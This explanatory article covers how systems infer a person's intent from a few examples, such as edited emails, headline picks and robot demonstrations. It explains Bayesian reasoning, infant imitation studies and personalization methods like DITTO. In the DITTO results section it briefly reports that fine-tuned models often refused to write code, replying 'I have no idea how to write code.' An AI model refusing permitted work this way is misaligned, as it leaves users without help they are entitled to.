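# Learning what a person wants from a few demonstrations, and what matched pairs of examples leave out

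## What does it mean to learn what someone wants from a few examples?

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine learning methods in which a person shows a system examples of a task done the way they want, instead of writing a program or instructions. The person might supply three emails in their own voice, a drawing before and after retouching, or one movement of a robot arm that they guide by hand. The system then has to apply what the person wanted to cases the examples don't cover. With only a few examples, the result depends largely on a guess about what the person had in mind.

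Suppose an AI assistant drafts this email for an office worker named Ana:

> Hi Sam, I hope you're well. I just wanted to check whether the report might be ready by Friday. Best wishes, Ana

Ana cuts it from 22 words to eight before she sends it:

> Sam, is the report ready for Friday? Ana

The next day a colleague, Maria, loses her father, and Ana asks the assistant to write a condolence note. What should the assistant do with the edit it saw the day before?

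The edited email is a demonstration, which is an example, made or chosen by a person, of the behaviour or output they want. The draft and the edited email form a matched pair, two linked items whose difference should show what the person wants. Ana's intent is what she wants across cases, including emails not yet written. The assistant has to work out that intent from the pair.

It could copy the output, storing Ana's eight words and producing them again. It could follow a rule that fits the output, such as "drop the greeting, the pleasantry and the sign-off, and put the point in one plain sentence". Or it could serve the intent behind the edit, which might be to spare a busy colleague from reading padding to reach a question. If Ana asks for the same reminder to Sam again, all three approaches produce the same email.

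Copying, following the rule and serving the intent give different results for the note to Maria. Copying would send a grieving woman a question about a report. For the rule, suppose the draft is "Dear Maria, I was so sorry to hear about your father. He was always kind to me when I visited. I'm thinking of you all. With love, Ana". The rule would turn this into "Maria, sorry about your father. Ana", which is harsh. An assistant that served the intent would probably leave the draft alone, because Maria isn't looking for a question and the note's whole content is its warmth.

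Ana's edit doesn't settle what she wants. She may dislike stock phrases everywhere, in which case the condolence note should lose "I'm thinking of you all" and keep the memory of the father. Or she and Sam may just be on curt terms. The pair is underspecified, meaning that it fits two or more intentions that disagree on new cases. The condolence note is a separating case, a new case on which those intentions give different answers. Another reminder to Sam would not be, so the assistant could write such reminders for a year without anyone finding out which intention it had learned.

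The assistant could also conclude from the pair alone that Ana dislikes the letter w, since four words in the draft begin with it and none in the edited email do. Nobody would take this idea seriously, because people have a prior, which is how likely a learner thinks each possible intention is before it sees the examples. People apply a rich prior about office emails to Ana's edit without noticing, but a machine has to acquire one.

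### What kind of evidence an edit is

Ana's edit can reach a learning system in several forms, and each form preserves something different.

If the assistant keeps only the finished email, it has a single demonstration. That email shows one thing Ana was willing to send but not what she turned down, so the assistant can't infer whether she cares about brevity or just had little to say that morning.

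A before-and-after pair also includes the draft and puts it first, so it shows how one text was changed into another. A reader can now see what Ana deleted, though not why she deleted it. Any input paired with its wanted output has the same form, such as a photograph and its retouched copy.

A preference pair is a matched pair of answers to the same request, one of which somebody has marked as better. Here the request is to ask Sam about the report. Both emails answer it, and by writing her own, Ana marked it as the better one. Such a pair shows that answers should be more like one and less like the other, but not whether even the better one is good.

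Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) address this ambiguity in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. They use the same user edits to train one model on the edited text as the wanted answer and another on the draft and edited text as a preference pair. They also penalize each draft by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn it into the final text, so a draft the user leaves alone gets no penalty. They argue for the preference reading on the grounds that users may improve a draft only partway. If Ana was in a hurry, her version is better than the draft but may still be far from the email she would like best. They prove that which reading does better depends on the user, the data and the model. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), on edits to clinical documentation, likewise warns against treating every edit a clinician makes as a correct answer.

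The forms also differ in how much a model can learn from one example. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), one member of the team wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of answers from a small language model. Training on the 500 judgements worked less well than using the team's own method on the four demonstrations. One person's judgements are weak evidence for exactly how many judgements would equal one demonstration. But the team plausibly suggests that when both answers come from the model, neither looks much like what the person would have written, so choosing between them reveals little. An edit like Ana's partly avoids this problem because one of the two versions is hers.

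### How a language model uses examples

An assistant like Ana's runs on a language model, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), it extends "The color of the sky" with "is" and then "blue". The model can be given examples in two ways. Few-shot prompting puts them in the model's input, the prompt, without changing the weights, so they stop having an effect once they are no longer in the input. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the examples, changing its weights, typically to make similar outputs more probable.

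Prompting with matched pairs can be very simple. The templates in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) give the model its original summary of an article, the user's revised summary, and more such pairs, then ask it to summarize a new article in light of those edits. Another template has the model list the preferences it infers from an edit, and a later prompt tells it to follow that list closely. For Ana, the list might include "prefers short, direct emails", and a model following it would write the brutal version of the email to Maria.

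*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes a system that plans outreach, drafts the emails, and stores more of the circumstances of each edit. In its sample record, the user changed "Best regards," to "Thanks," when first writing to Jack about available dates. A record that Ana cut the pleasantries *when chasing a colleague for a report* would at least leave open whether she wants them cut from a condolence note, though somebody would still have to decide which circumstances mattered.

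### From recorded keystrokes to inferred goals

The idea is older than language models. In *Programming by Example*, Halbert (1984) described it as already a long-standing practice with industrial robots. A worker moves the robot's arm through a job, or steers it from a control panel, and the robot records the movements and repeats them. For office computers, Halbert summed it up as "Do What I Did", and he built a version called SmallStar on a simulation of the Xerox Star office system.

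He also saw that users usually don't want an action repeated exactly. Suppose a user starts recording and moves a document out of a folder. The resulting program could move that particular document, the first document in the folder, or any document in it. The recorded action is the same in each case, and the system has no access to the user's reason for choosing the document. SmallStar filled in a default description of the choice, which the user could open and correct.

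In *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 collection on systems of this kind, Kay thought that people's intents vary so widely that a computer could recognise only the simplest unless the context was severely restricted. Cypher, who edited the collection, illustrates how pure copying fails. A macro recorder, which stores mouse movements and keystrokes, records a user dragging the document "May Advertisement" to a backup disk. When the recording is replayed after the icons have moved, the same drag drops "Phone Numbers" into the "Price List" folder.

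Roboticists wanted demonstrations because experts can often demonstrate a task that they could not program, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, records what a person did in each situation and trains the system to do the same. ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988, learned from human driving in this way. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) contrasts cloning with methods that look for the intent of a motion and ignore its low-level details.

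One motion can serve several intents. In an example from *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019), a person who moves a box of crackers achieves two things at once, and getting the box into storage may not have been the goal. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) argue in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* that cloning methods need hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task because of this gap between what a person did and why. Even then, these methods can fail when the layout of the room changes. Their robot infers a purpose from one to three demonstrations and plans new movements to achieve it.

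A more mathematical line of work began with Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), which posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that score well on a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from observed behaviour. For Ana, a good reward function would rate the eight-word email above the draft and the warm condolence note above the curt one.

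Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. They regarded the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. But their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, also points out that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* then took up tasks like driving, because a driver trades off several aims at once and would find it hard to write down how much weight each one gets.

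People are also inconsistent, and Ana might occasionally leave "Best wishes" in by mistake. Much of this work therefore assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational, meaning that they pick better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Without this allowance for error, a single mistake would rule out the true intent.

The same problem arises when language models are used for everyday writing. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a model's token-by-token writing fits the reinforcement learning framework except that nobody has a reward function for a good email, so developers have to construct one from data about people. Most of the field uses data about many people, but the personalised systems of Shaikh and colleagues and others try to do this for one person.

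### Why there are only a few examples

One person will not write very many examples. Shaikh and colleagues say fine-tuning usually requires around 1,000 samples, which they call "unreasonably high effort" for an individual. They designed their method for fewer than ten demonstrations. In their user study, they asked each of 16 participants for just four emails, to mimic someone who wants to do as little work as possible.

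Ana could tell the assistant what she wants, but Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give several reasons why this is difficult: people have imperfect insight into their own preferences, the preferences can be too vague to put into words, and an instruction has to anticipate odd cases. Somebody who says they enjoy articles about tennis may follow the professional circuit or may want to fix their serve. Examples can be ambiguous too, since a few tennis articles don't show whether that person would enjoy tennis satire. Misra and colleagues add that users may be unaware of some of their preferences.

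The study by Shaikh and colleagues also directly compared telling a model what you want with showing it. The 16 participants wrote and revised their own prompts for GPT-4, then compared emails without knowing which method had produced them. Emails from their own prompts won 46.9% of comparisons, and emails from a prompt that held their four example emails won 51.6%. The difference is six wins in the 128 comparisons that each method took part in, so it hardly shows that examples beat instructions. It does suggest that a careful instruction is no better than four emails, even though many of the participants were PhD students who already knew how to prompt a model. Emails from a model fine-tuned on the same four examples with the team's own method won 68.8%.

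An instruction from Ana would also leave something out. "Keep my emails short and skip the pleasantries" accurately describes her changes to the email to Sam, but following it would ruin the condolence note to Maria. To write a better instruction, she would have had to think of condolence notes while she was following up on a report.

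## How can a few examples point to one intention?

Ana's edited email fits many intents, but a colleague who saw it would seriously consider only two or three. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how a learner could narrow down the possible intents in the same way. For each intent, the learner multiplies the prior (how probable the intent was before the learner saw the examples) by the likelihood (how probable these examples are if the person has that intent).

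P(intent | examples) ∝ P(intent) × P(examples | intent)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner calculates the product for each intent, then scales the products so that they add up to 100%. An intent gets a high probability if it was plausible to begin with and makes the examples unsurprising. The idea that Ana dislikes the letter w has a high likelihood, and its probability is low only because its prior is low.

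### Three headlines out of a hundred

Suppose a copywriter sends a client 100 headlines and the client picks three, all short questions. Hypothesis A is that the client likes short headlines, and 40 of the 100 are short. Hypothesis B is that the client likes short questions, and only 10 of those 40 are questions. Most clients the copywriter has met just want short headlines, so A gets a prior of 0.8 and B gets 0.2.

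We first assume that the client draws at random from the headlines she likes and may draw the same one twice. If A is true, each short question has a 1 in 40 chance of coming up on any draw. If B is true, the chance is 1 in 10. Each pick therefore favours B by 4 to 1, and three picks favour it by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. The prior favoured A by 4 to 1, so B ends up ahead by 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. The two hypotheses were level after one pick, and B was at 80% after two.

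Everything the client picked is consistent with A, that she likes every short headline. But if A were true, the chance of her picking three questions in a row would be only 1 in 64, whereas under B she would be certain to.

Now assume that the copywriter chose the three headlines and the client only approved them. A client who likes short headlines would approve all three, and so would a client who likes only short questions. Both hypotheses give her approval a probability of 1, so B stays at 20%. The same headlines no longer help the copywriter tell A from B, because the client didn't choose them.

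Ana's edit has some of both. She chose to open with just "Sam", out of everything she could have written. She kept the words "report" and "Friday" from the assistant's draft, as she would have done with almost any intent.

### Allowing for mistakes

The random draw assumes that the client never picks a headline she doesn't like. A noisily rational demonstrator sometimes will. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, write the likelihood for such a person as:

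P(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d))

Here d is a demonstration, r is a reward function that stands for one possible intent, and r(d) is the reward it assigns to d. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. To get the probability of a demonstration, the learner divides exp(r(d)) by the sum of exp(r(d)) over every demonstration the person could have given, so the probability depends on what else the person could have done.

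The exponential turns differences in reward into ratios of probability. A demonstration with a reward one point higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, whether the rewards are 1 and 2 or 101 and 102. If Ana can send only the draft or her eight-word version, and her version's reward is one point higher, she sends her version 73% of the time.

Many versions add a setting for how error-prone the person is. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues divide the reward by a number λ, often called the temperature, before taking the exponential. At a λ of 0.5, Ana would send the better email 88% of the time, and at a λ of 2, only 62%. As λ approaches zero, she becomes certain to pick the best option, and as it grows, her choices become random. For a task with several steps, Ho and colleagues score each action by the reward it brings plus the best reward still obtainable afterwards.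 They then multiply the probabilities of the actions to get the probability of the whole demonstration.

Allowing for some noise in the client's choices makes the copywriter less sure, but also less easily misled. Say a headline the client likes is worth 3 to her and any other is worth 0, with λ at 1. Each short question then favours B by about 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and after three of them the probability of B is 87% instead of 94%. If her third pick had been a short statement, the strict version would have ruled B out. The noisy version leaves B at about 25%, because she might have picked the statement by mistake.

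### Showing and doing

So far the client has picked what she likes without thinking about what the copywriter will infer from her choices. People who are trying to teach do think about what the learner will infer. Ho and colleagues give the example of teaching what an even number is. A teacher who draws even numbers at random from a finite list, with repeats allowed, is as likely to produce {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}. But a beginner who sees the first set will probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2.

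Their model of a teacher is built on top of the model of a person who is merely doing the task:

P(d | r) ∝ P(r | d)^α

The term on the right is how strongly an observer who assumed the person was just doing the task would believe in the true reward function after seeing the demonstration. The teacher favours demonstrations that make this belief strong. The exponent α sets how consistently the teacher does so. At zero the teacher chooses at random, and at very high values the teacher always chooses the most informative demonstration.

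In the headline case, suppose the client likes all short headlines and wants the copywriter to know it. Showing three questions would be a poor choice, since she can foresee that the copywriter will conclude B. With α at 1, she would show three questions about once in 1,072 times, compared with once in 64 if she drew at random. The same three headlines now favour B by 1,072 to 1, which puts the probability of B at 99.6%, compared with 94% when she picked at random and 20% when she merely approved them.

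Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach this way. In one experiment, 59 online participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half only had to reach the goal. The others had to show a partner where it was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. For most of their length, some routes to one goal look like routes to another. For two of the goals, participants who were showing a partner took the route that made the goal clearer an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

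In a second experiment, with 58 participants, each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant two points when stepped on. The people doing the task took efficient paths. The people showing it wandered across several safe colours, and some looped back and forth over them. The showing group returned to tiles they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the doing group, but earned just as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the tiles' true values better from the showing group's paths than from the doing group's, even though the algorithm doesn't account for teaching.

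We could go further and build a learner that expects to be taught, and so treats a pause or a repetition as a message. Ho, Cushman and colleagues stress that this depends on a shared understanding that the person means to convey something. Ana wasn't trying to teach a learner when she cut the pleasantries from her email to chase a report.

Milli and Dragan work out what happens when a learner misjudges whether a person is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to find out whether they may also walk on the grass. It sees a person take the pavement. Someone who was only trying to get somewhere would take either route equally often if the grass were allowed, so a robot that starts out undecided and reads people literally should now be two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. Someone who was teaching would have walked on the grass if it were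 allowed, so a robot that expects teaching, which Milli and Dragan call pedagogic, becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. That certainty is unfounded if the person was just walking home.

The literal robot can also err, by drawing too weak a conclusion from a person who is teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that this is the safer mistake whenever the person and the robot share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess. The literal robot is by definition the best match for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person. A teacher adapts their demonstrations to the literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person. A literal robot with a teacher therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

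They then tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected, where the robot had to infer which of eight reward functions was correct. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though not statistically significantly so. This result was more surprising, because the pedagogic robot's model of teaching had been fitted to this kind of behaviour and should have given it an advantage.

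Part of the reason is that not everyone teaches. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of participants in the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot. So real teachers must differ from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help either.

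Milli and Dragan use a small artificial dataset to prove that better prediction of behaviour can even make inference of intent worse. One behaviour occurs only under the first of two intents, another only under the second, and a third under both. Only the shared behaviour leaves the intent uncertain, so predicting the other two well doesn't improve inference. The model that predicts worse infers intent better because its error on the shared behaviour happens to cancel an error in the learner's prior, which treats the two intents as equally common when one is twice as common as the other. The case is contrived, but a designer who tunes a model of people until it predicts them well could easily run into something like it.

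### What infants make of a single act

People seem to read intent from single actions all the time, and psychologists have looked for the beginnings of this ability in infants. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely describe the best-known test, a 2002 study that two of them helped to run. Infants aged 14 months watched an adult switch on a lamp by bending down and touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it after she had said she was cold and was using both hands to hold a blanket around herself. When the infants got the lamp, 69% of those who had seen free hands tried the head touch, compared with 21% of those who had seen occupied hands.

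In Bayesian terms, the occupied hands limit what else the adult could have done. If she can't use her hands and wants the lamp on, she is likely to touch it with her head. If her hands are free, a head touch is very unlikely when she only wants the lamp on, so she must have had some further reason to use her head. The original team proposed a similar explanation and called the effect rational imitation.

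Several laboratories have reproduced the effect, but the explanation is in doubt. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first reproduced the result, with 71% of infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 29% when they were occupied. They suspected that the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket simply distracted the infants. For another group, the adult put the blanket on five minutes early and played with the infant while wearing it. Her hands were just as occupied, and the infants had longer to notice, yet 73% of them copied the head touch. If infants were reasoning about what she could do with her hands, the figure should have stayed low. The reverse test, adding a distraction while her hands were free, was less convincing. With two red smiley faces on the table, 53% copied, which did not differ reliably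 from either of the original conditions.

A third explanation is that infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend down, and may find it easier to copy an adult who does the same. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which the adult kept a ball under each hand on the table. Her hands were busy, but infants copied her about as readily as when her hands were free. Buttelmann and Zmyj had already objected that other explanations fit the posture results too (*Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, 2012). Posture also can't explain the results for infants who had got used to the blanket, because that adult's hands were nowhere near the table.

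Király and colleagues have themselves given up the original explanation. They point out that it couldn't be disproved, because both copying the head touch and not copying it counted as evidence that infants were reasoning about efficiency. In their new account, infants treat the odd method as part of the lesson when someone is evidently teaching them and circumstances don't explain the method. In an experiment with 69 infants, the adult either talked to the infant and made eye contact or performed the same head touch without acknowledging the infant. The free-hands effect appeared only when she addressed the infant, with 65% copying against 24%.

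They also found that infants didn't copy the adult's exact movement. All of them tried the lamp with their hands first. Of the 28 who went on to use their heads, only three touched it with the forehead as the adult had. Others used the mouth, nose or cheek, or only leaned close. The infants seem to have learned "touch it with your head". In a further experiment, the adult stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark. Far fewer infants copied her, even though she had addressed them in the same way.

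Heimann and colleagues did not find the effect in their study of 63 children. In their study, 46% copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. The adult never said or mimed that she was cold, so the children may not have understood why her hands were covered. Later results are also mixed. *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members*, by Altınok, Király and Gergely, summarises research in which infants copied the head touch selectively from speakers of their own language, but a follow-up with slightly older infants found this only when the demonstration was on video. Most of these experiments had around 15 infants in each group, so the result could change if a few infants behaved differently. The experiments support the claim that infants copy only parts of what they see, but they are weak evidence that infants choose those parts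 by working out what a rational adult would have done.

### The same inference in a robot

A robot can make that calculation explicitly by using a planner to work out what a rational person would have done. Zandonati and colleagues built their system, Rational Inverse Reasoning, on this idea. Its hypotheses are short computer programs. One might express "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". When run on a new scene, that program finds the utensils, sorts them and gives the planner a list of goals and constraints.

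No one could list every such program in advance, so a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) proposes plausible ones. These proposals supply most of the prior. The planner discards any program that the demonstration doesn't satisfy and scores the rest by how probable they make the demonstration. To do this, it generates other ways the person could have reached the same goal and compares them with what the person did. If someone carries a mug to a coaster by way of the sink, the detour is evidence that the sink mattered, but only if a more direct route was open. The system treats people as noisily rational both in which strategy they choose and in how smoothly they carry it out. It also assumes that they prefer strategies with many good ways to succeed over those that depend on one lucky movement.

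The system applies the arithmetic from the headline example to narrow hypotheses. Suppose the person put the mug on the coaster and kept it upright throughout. This fits both "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright". Most movements that satisfy the looser goal tilt the mug, so an upright mug would be a coincidence under that goal, like three questions from a client who likes anything short. To measure how likely that coincidence is, the system samples movements for the looser goal and calculates what share of them, weighted towards the efficient ones, also meets the stricter goal. The scores then go back to the vision-language model, which revises its programs, and the cycle repeats.

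Zandonati and colleagues first tried this on 35 simulated tasks that involved sliding shapes around a table. They compared the full system with the same vision-language model without the planner's scores. On the 25 spatial tasks, the full system succeeded in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three. Without the scores, success rose only from 19% to 22%, so the extra demonstrations helped much more when the system could weigh them. On ten harder tasks with conditions and counting, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes if there isn't, the success rate after three demonstrations was 24% with the scores and 14% without.

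On four longer tidying and sorting tasks with a real robot arm, the system found the right intent in three of them, whether it had one demonstration or three. Its plans succeeded in new scenes 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. When the team removed the planner's scoring, the success rate after three demonstrations fell to 10%. That comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because a variant without the scoring did better when the team also withheld the detailed reconstruction of the scene, which the model had been fitting its programs to too closely. The team reports a lead of 28 percentage points over its vision-language baselines with three demonstrations, which is probably the fairer figure. These percentages count successful plans, and missed and dropped grasps caused further failures on the physical robot.

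Four tasks are too few to show how often such a system would understand someone in an ordinary kitchen. But the large gain from scoring suggests that a learner needs both a good supply of plausible guesses and a way to tell which one makes the demonstration least surprising.

### What the learner has to assume

All of these methods can be confidently wrong, because the calculation rests on assumptions that a few examples can't check.

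1. The true intent is among the learner's hypotheses. Bayes' rule shares out 100% among whatever is on the list. If the client actually likes headlines about money, and her three short questions all happened to mention it, a copywriter who has only thought of A and B still ends up 94% sure of B. The robot's planner could only pick things up, move them and place them, so an intent that involved pouring was out of its reach.

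2. The person acts well enough by their intent. The noisy model forgives random slips, provided that λ is roughly right. It does not forgive a habit that pulls the person the same way every time, and such habits are common enough to cause trouble however many examples the person gives.

3. The learner knows how the person chose the examples. Three identical headlines left B at 20%, 94% or 99.6% depending on this alone. A system that stores examples without recording where they came from has thrown this information away.

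4. The prior is sensible. If the copywriter had thought that only one client in a hundred likes short questions, the three random picks would have raised B to just 39%. With so few examples the prior still counts for a lot, and in a language model it comes out of training, where nobody wrote it down.

5. New cases call for the same intent. The client may have chosen short questions because the headlines were for a holiday brochure. If the next job is a notice about a product recall, the copywriter could be right about all three picks and still write the wrong headline.

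## How do systems turn a handful of examples into behaviour?

Suppose Ana has now edited four of the assistant's email drafts. A learner that applied Bayes' rule literally would list the intents she might have and score each against the four emails. Most methods for language models work without such a list. Developers put the examples in the prompt, fine-tune the model on them, have a model write down what the person seems to prefer, or fit a reward function that scores possible answers. These four methods retain different information about Ana from one email to the next, and they fail in different ways.

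### Putting the examples in the prompt

Few-shot prompting stores Ana's emails word for word and nothing else about her. The model has to infer what the emails have in common each time it writes, and it leaves no record of what it inferred. The method assumes that the model will pick up the right pattern, and that four emails can outweigh the style it learned from an enormous amount of other text.

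Examples in the prompt help a model write like a particular author. Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-4 seven texts by each of 20 authors and had a judge pick whichever output sounded more like the author. With the texts in its prompt, GPT-4's share of wins against other methods rose from 32% to 64% on emails and blog posts, and from 19% to 54% on news articles. But varying the number of texts didn't improve the results, which still sounded like GPT-4. The team suspects that earlier training on many people's preferences had fixed the model's style too firmly for a prompt to undo.

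A long prompt can also make answers worse. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave a small Llama model four or eight preference pairs from each simulated user, about 3,000 tokens in all. A judge compared its answers with those of the same model without information about the user. With the pairs, the model won 49% of comparisons on explaining science, 53% on media reviews and only 35% on role play. The role-play pairs covered many topics and had little in common with the next request, so they mostly distracted the model.

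Larger models did much better. On the science explanations, the same kind of prompt won 72% of comparisons for Claude 4 Sonnet and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the weakness that researchers have found in few-shot prompting may therefore be due to the models they tested.

### Training on the examples

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. To fine-tune a model for one person, developers usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A company can then run one large model and keep a small file for each customer. Ordinary fine-tuning makes Ana's exact words more likely, which is meant to make her kind of email more likely too. With only four emails, the model can easily memorise them without learning to write others like them.

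Shaikh and colleagues designed their method, DITTO, to get more out of the same few texts. They assume that whatever Ana wrote is better than anything the model would have written in reply to the same request. Each of her emails can then supply as many preference pairs as the model can write inferior answers. The method works like this:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, and keep a frozen copy of the result as a reference.
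2. For each request that a demonstration answers, have the current model write several answers of its own.
3. Rank all the texts, with the demonstrations at the top, then the current model's answers, then the answers from earlier rounds, oldest last.
4. Draw batches of preference pairs from the ranking. In each batch, 70% of the pairs set a demonstration against an answer from the current model, 20% set a demonstration against an older answer, and 10% set a newer answer against an older one.
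5. Adjust the weights to favour the better text in each pair, then go back to step 2 with the updated model.

The adjustment uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. For each pair, it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to make smaller:

loss = −log σ( α log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − α log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

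Here x is the request, y_w is the better answer and y_l is the worse one. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how much a change in probability counts.

The two logarithms measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each answer. Both are zero at the start, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of Ana's email and halves that of the model's own answer, with α at 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

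This is the same model of a noisily rational demonstrator, written differently. If one of Ana's two options has a reward z points higher, she picks it with probability σ(z), which is 73% for a one-point difference, as before. DPO treats α log(π/π_ref) as the reward of an answer. The loss is low when these rewards make Ana's choices likely, so DITTO is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the language model also serves as the reward function.

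DITTO makes the strong assumption that the demonstration is always better than the model's own answers, so it trains the model away from those answers even when Ana would have preferred one of them to her email. Newer answers aren't guaranteed to be better than older ones either. Shaikh and colleagues only observed that the models tended to improve from round to round. The loss also doesn't separate what Ana cares about from what her emails happen to share. If all four mention Friday and the model's answers don't, training will favour mentioning Friday as well as being brief.

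#### How well DITTO worked

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO in 2024 on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They trained it separately for each of 20 writers, using seven texts per writer. Ten wrote emails and blog posts, and ten wrote news articles. GPT-4 judged the results, and DITTO won an average of 77% of its comparisons with other methods. It won 72% on emails and blog posts, where fine-tuning alone won 57%, and 83% on news articles, where fine-tuning alone won 74%. On emails and blog posts, its lead over GPT-4 prompted with the seven texts was not statistically significant.

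A language model used as a judge tends to favour text like its own, so the team also ran the study with 16 people. Participants could produce their four emails by editing GPT-4's drafts. These emails covered two tasks, and participants then compared the methods' emails on two other tasks of their own.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 55.5% |
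| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with the participant's own prompt | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no examples | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant, although it ran on Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4. Stock phrases may explain part of the lead, since GPT-4's emails more often contained lines like "hope this message finds you well". Both models date from 2023, so these margins are a poor guide to how the methods would compare on a current model.

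The team also tested versions of DITTO with parts removed or changed, using the emails and blog posts. The full method won 70.1% of comparisons. Without the pairs that set newer answers against older ones, it won 68.1%, so the least certain part of the ranking contributed little. Without the pairs that set demonstrations against older answers, it won 63.6%. When the model wrote all its answers at the start instead of after each round, it won 57.3%. Updating the frozen copy in every round caused the largest drop, to 45.8%, probably because it let the model memorise the few texts it had.

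More demonstrations helped, but the gains slowed after three. Compared with one demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three by 11.9% and seven by 15.4%. Training on seven texts took about 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. It also damaged other abilities. The trained models often refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the LoRA add-on for such requests removed the damage completely.

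#### Cheaper ways to get the same effect

Several later methods try to avoid a separate training run for each person. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork takes a person's examples as input and produces a LoRA add-on directly. A phone can do this even though it lacks the memory to fine-tune the model.

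The hypernetwork first has to learn this from many other people. The team splits each person's examples into two groups. The hypernetwork turns one group into an add-on, and the team measures how well the model with that add-on predicts the other group. Training then adjusts the hypernetwork to improve those predictions. The team tested the method on new users' product reviews, Reddit posts and scholarly article titles. With the add-ons, the model's output shared as many words with the users' real texts as any rival method's output did, or nearly as many. On reviews and Reddit posts, the add-ons usually increased this overlap for more than three quarters of users, compared with one model trained for everyone.

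In Bayesian terms, the other users supply the prior. The hypernetwork works for Ana if she resembles some of them or falls between them. Augenstein and colleagues warn that it would work poorly for an unusual writer, and that only training on that person's own texts would be likely to help much.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, leave the weights alone and try to calculate what fine-tuning would have done to the model's next word. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every token a score. The method corrects those scores:

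z_new = z_old + η Σ M_s r_s

Here z is the list of scores for the next token, and r_s is the gap between what the author wrote at position s of an earlier text and what the model predicted there. If Ana's next word was "thanks" and the model gave it a 10% probability, the gap for "thanks" is 0.9. M_s converts that gap into a correction for the text the model is writing now, η sets the size of the correction, and Σ adds the corrections from all positions.

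To estimate M_s, the program runs the model several times on the old and new texts, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. If the predictions for the two texts tend to shift together, a correction to one should carry over to the other.

When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote titles for scholarly papers, the method scored 0.440 for word overlap with the author's real title, compared with 0.461 for fine-tuning and 0.372 for a prompt with five excerpts. In a comparison with limited budgets, Zhang and colleagues nearly matched fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation. The calculation assumes that the changes are small, because it treats the effect of training as linear.

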